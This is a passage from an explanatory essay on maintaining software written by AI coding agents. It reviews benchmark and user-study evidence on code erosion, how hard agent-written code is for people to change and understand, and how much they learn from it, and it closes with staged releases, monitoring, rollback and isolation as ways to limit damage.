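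Lattner's review suggests that the compiler wasn't especially strange. An expert could understand its design, even if nobody had read all 100,000 lines. The agents' trouble may have come from their own limits. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent had to work from the code and other agents' notes. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, may also have been too weak. Its predecessor could produce a compiler that passed large test collections but couldn't compile any big project. One new version therefore made a large difference, and Anthropic has released several since.

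### Agents that build on their own work

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested more systematically whether agents can keep extending a program. It contains 36 problems, divided into a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python files, and later has to make it handle other languages and more complicated searches. At each stage, the agent receives the new requirements and its existing code, but no record of the earlier conversation.

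None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8 per cent of the stages. This measure is harsh because each stage repeats all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can cause every later stage to fail. The figure was 28.1 per cent when counting only the tests for the newest requirements. The agents also never saw the tests, whereas a real team would let them run the old ones after every change.

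Orlanski and colleagues also measured *structural erosion*, the tendency of a program's complexity to pile up in a few functions. They gave each function a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, which rises by one with each simple decision. Erosion is the share of the program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, which weighs 12 × √100 = 120. It also has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines, which together weigh 10 × 3 × √16 = 120. Erosion is 50 per cent. If the agent handles the next request by adding three decisions and 44 lines to the big function, that function's weight rises to 15 × √144 = 180 and erosion rises to 60 per cent.

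Erosion increased in 77 per cent of the runs. Agents told to write good code started with cleaner code, but it then got worse just as quickly. Agents' code was about twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source projects. The study doesn't prove that erosion caused the failed tests, and the models date from spring 2026 or earlier. Still, it is a reason to doubt that an agent can keep patching a program indefinitely.

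Defenders can reply that the agent should rewrite the program instead of patching it. This works only if the team has recorded every requirement it has added. An agent that rewrites the program from the specification will leave out any requirement that exists only in the code, and nobody will know until a customer complains.

### Do people find AI-written code harder to change?

People may have to take over where agents get stuck. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled experiment on whether AI-assisted code is harder for people to change. Of the 151 participants, 95 per cent were professional developers. Some added a feature to a recipe website, with or without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 75 others to extend the resulting code without AI.

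In an experiment by Borg and colleagues, participants who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to extend it, compared with 173 for those who inherited code written without AI. The difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.56), and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the extended code didn't differ significantly either. This is fairly good evidence that AI assistance doesn't make code much harder to extend, but the experiment took place in late 2024, when people still steered their AI assistants closely.

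Studies of public projects cover code that agents wrote with more freedom. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 1,000 files from 100 popular projects and found that AI-written files changed less often than human-written ones. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that developers changed code by the agents Copilot and Codex no sooner than human code in the same projects. Within two weeks, developers changed 12.0 per cent of the lines written by another agent, Devin, slightly more than the 9.6 per cent for human code.

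These results are reassuring, but a file may go unchanged because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody dares to change it. The studies also cover only code that projects had accepted, and presumably little of it was unreadable.

People still do most of the upkeep on agent-written code. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), they made 88.6 per cent of the changes to code from supervised agents and 85.7 per cent of the changes to Devin's code. These projects, at least, had hardly begun to rely on agents to repair such code.

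### How well do developers know code they didn't write?

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chat assistant. The researchers then planted four faults in each piece. They also gave each participant a previously unseen third piece with five faults.

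| Code | Faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The difference between the first two rows is real but modest, and in time per fault found it was only just significant (*p* = 0.043). The assistant had also saved about ten minutes of writing, while adding only 30 seconds to the search. That is a good trade-off for one short function a few minutes after writing it, but it could be a worse one for a large system a year later. The participants in the last row were closer to the position of someone repairing unread code, and they missed a third of the faults even though the code was short and readable.

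*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect with agents. In the study, 54 computer science students built a game website. Half used an agent that edited the code for them, and half used a chatbot that gave only general snippets. The agent's users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, which researchers usually call a large gap. But when both groups had to extend their websites without the agent, its users did about as well as the others, because starting with better code made up for understanding it less.

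Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that repair requires. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group wasn't significantly faster and averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others (*d* = 0.74, *p* = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, according to Anthropic. Scores also seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it for explanations or worked to understand its code averaged between 65 and 86 per cent, depending on their approach, while those who left most of the work to it averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. But the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

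Not every study finds a loss of comprehension. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 21 participants that found no major difference, and one with 15 in which an assistant improved people's work but not their understanding. Studies that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

Defenders can fairly object that these experiments took the AI away before testing people, while an engineer in a real outage would have an agent to help. But someone still has to decide whether to believe the agent's diagnosis. In the ledger example, deciding took one well-chosen test, which a developer with little practice at finding errors might not think of.

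### Limiting the damage

Companies can also prepare for failures they don't expect to understand. One method is *staged release*, where a few users get the new version first. Suppose the ledger handles 10 million payments a day and a new version starts with 1 per cent of them, or 100,000. If it gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, it will make about 100 mistakes on the first day instead of 10,000, and the team will probably notice. If it gets one in a million wrong, there is a 90 per cent chance that the first day will pass without a mistake. A week's trial would also miss the clock fault, which takes seven weeks to appear, and Microsoft's bug lasted more than three months even in full use.

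Monitoring can continue after the trial ends. Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, which sells monitoring tools, told LeadDev that monitoring is a good basis for catching problems in live software, but that the usual measurements can miss a slow decline in quality, as when Anthropic accidentally gave users worse answers from its models. Such a fault shows up in how many attempts users need to get what they want, not in response times or error rates. A ledger's fraud filter could similarly get slowly worse while every payment went through on time.

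Once the team notices a problem, going back to the previous version is often the quickest remedy, and the team doesn't need to understand the fault to do it. Developers can also put a new function behind a *feature flag*, a switch that turns it off without a new release. Reversal gets harder with time. If the new ledger has stored three months of payments in a format that the old one can't read, somebody has to convert them first. Undoing Microsoft's July fix would also have brought back whatever problem it was meant to solve. Reversing the software doesn't return stolen money or make leaked files private again.

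Isolation limits how far a failure spreads. A bank could divide its customers among ten copies of the ledger, so that a corrupted record in one copy would affect only a tenth of them. This doesn't help if every copy has the same fault and the same condition triggers it in all of them at once. Ten ledgers started on the same morning would all begin charging customers twice at the same moment seven weeks later. Starting them on different days would spread the failures out, and the bank could do that as a routine precaution without knowing about the fault.

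None of these methods is enough for an insulin pump. Suppose its controller used the ledger's faulty clock to avoid repeating a dose. After seven weeks it might deliver one twice, and an alarm a minute later would be too late to prevent the overdose. A staged release would only reduce the number of patients at risk. If the pump had no internet connection, the maker couldn't restore an earlier version remotely and would have to find every patient using the pump. This is one reason safety rules for such devices require so much evidence before release. The maker could have found this fault in advance by starting a test with the clock near its limit, but only if somebody knew or suspected that the clock had a limit.
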